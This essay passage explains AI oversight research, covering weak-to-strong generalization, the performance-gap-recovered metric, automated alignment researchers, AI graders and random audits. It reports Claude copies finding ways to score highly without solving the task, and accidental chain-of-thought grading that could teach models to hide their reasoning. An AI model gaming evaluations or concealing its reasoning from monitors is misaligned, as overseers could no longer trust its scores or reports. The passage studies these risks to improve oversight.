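A more radical alternative is to accept that evaluators will make mistakes and rely on the model to learn the correct behavior despite them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by researchers at OpenAI, studied this by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models often outperformed the weaker models that supplied their labels. In the intended use, people would supply the labels instead.

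This can happen because the strong model already knows things that its teacher doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that complementary knowledge explains how a student that is 60% accurate can learn from a 70% accurate teacher and reach 75%. The teacher shows the student what the task is, and the student combines this with what it knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a similar idea mathematically for small neural networks, which are much simpler than language models.

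Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the student's score when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 90%, and the student actually scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* described an attempt to use AI to improve this method. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising techniques and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 would raise the student's score to about 67%, and a PGR of 0.97 would raise it to about 89%.

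The models were very small, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement did not carry over to production. The copies of Claude also had an evaluation server that scored their ideas. Without correct labels, nobody could have calculated the PGR or known which ideas to keep. Anthropic reports that the copies sometimes found unexpected ways to score highly without solving the problem, and concludes that the main difficulty is now designing evaluations that such agents can't exploit.

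The student may also learn to imitate its teacher's mistakes. Random mistakes may do little harm because they don't form a pattern. But if English speakers consistently approve *embarazada* ("pregnant") as a translation of "embarrassed", a model that knows Spanish could learn either to translate correctly or to write what looks right to an English speaker, and the second fits the labels better. Assisted evaluation would still be useful here, because evaluators could use a dictionary to avoid the mistakes that the student is most likely to copy.

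### What the laboratories do

AI companies already use AI for a large part of the judging. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a disclosure by OpenAI about how it trained some recent models. Other language models scored transcripts of these models' work, and the scores influenced the models' rewards. The graders had accidentally scored the models' written reasoning too. This could have taught the models to hide what they were thinking, although OpenAI argued that it hadn't damaged people's ability to monitor them. Redwood mostly agreed after reviewing the evidence. In this case, people checked the grading system rather than grading each output.

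Anthropic uses AI in a similar way in its safety research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) describes how Claude trained models to reduce failures such as deception. Public benchmarks and Petri, an automated auditing tool, measured whether Claude had succeeded. People still decided what to measure and whether to believe the result.

OpenAI's code reviewer is the clearest everyday use of assisted evaluation. Trębacz and colleagues report that more than 80% of the engineers' reactions to it were positive. These reactions show that engineers like the reviewer, but they don't measure how often it helps them catch a serious error.

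Google DeepMind's fact-checking study tested a more formal division of labour, in which people judged only the sentences the AI was unsure about. The study shows that such a system can work, but it isn't evidence that the company trains its models this way. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of any company's training still depends on people's judgements, or how much help those people get.

### People or AI evaluators?

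One argument for leaving evaluation to AI is scale. OpenAI's code reviewer handles more than 100,000 outside changes a day. If a person spent 50 minutes on each, as the people compared with CriticGPT typically did, the work would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days.

AI can also be more accurate than unassisted people, as Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant was. Even the best kind of assistance made little difference once people had practised. A developer could reasonably conclude that paying people to judge every output would make supervision slower and worse.

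However, the same study gives a reason to keep human evaluators, since they did better than the assistant on the sentences it was least confident about. They were useful because their mistakes differed from the assistant's. A second AI may not be useful in this way, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* warns that similarity between models weakens their supervision of one another.

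People also have to decide what the AI evaluator should reward. More capable AI can predict how people would judge sarcasm or a risky plan, but only people can correct it if it predicts wrongly. They can do this without judging every output.

Developers could let AI make most of the judgements and have people audit a random sample. Suppose an AI evaluator makes 100,000 judgements and gets 2% of them wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain about ten errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. But if the auditors recognised only half of the errors, they would estimate the rate at 1%, and if they recognised none, at zero. Getting help from the same AI wouldn't solve this, because it made the errors that the auditors missed.
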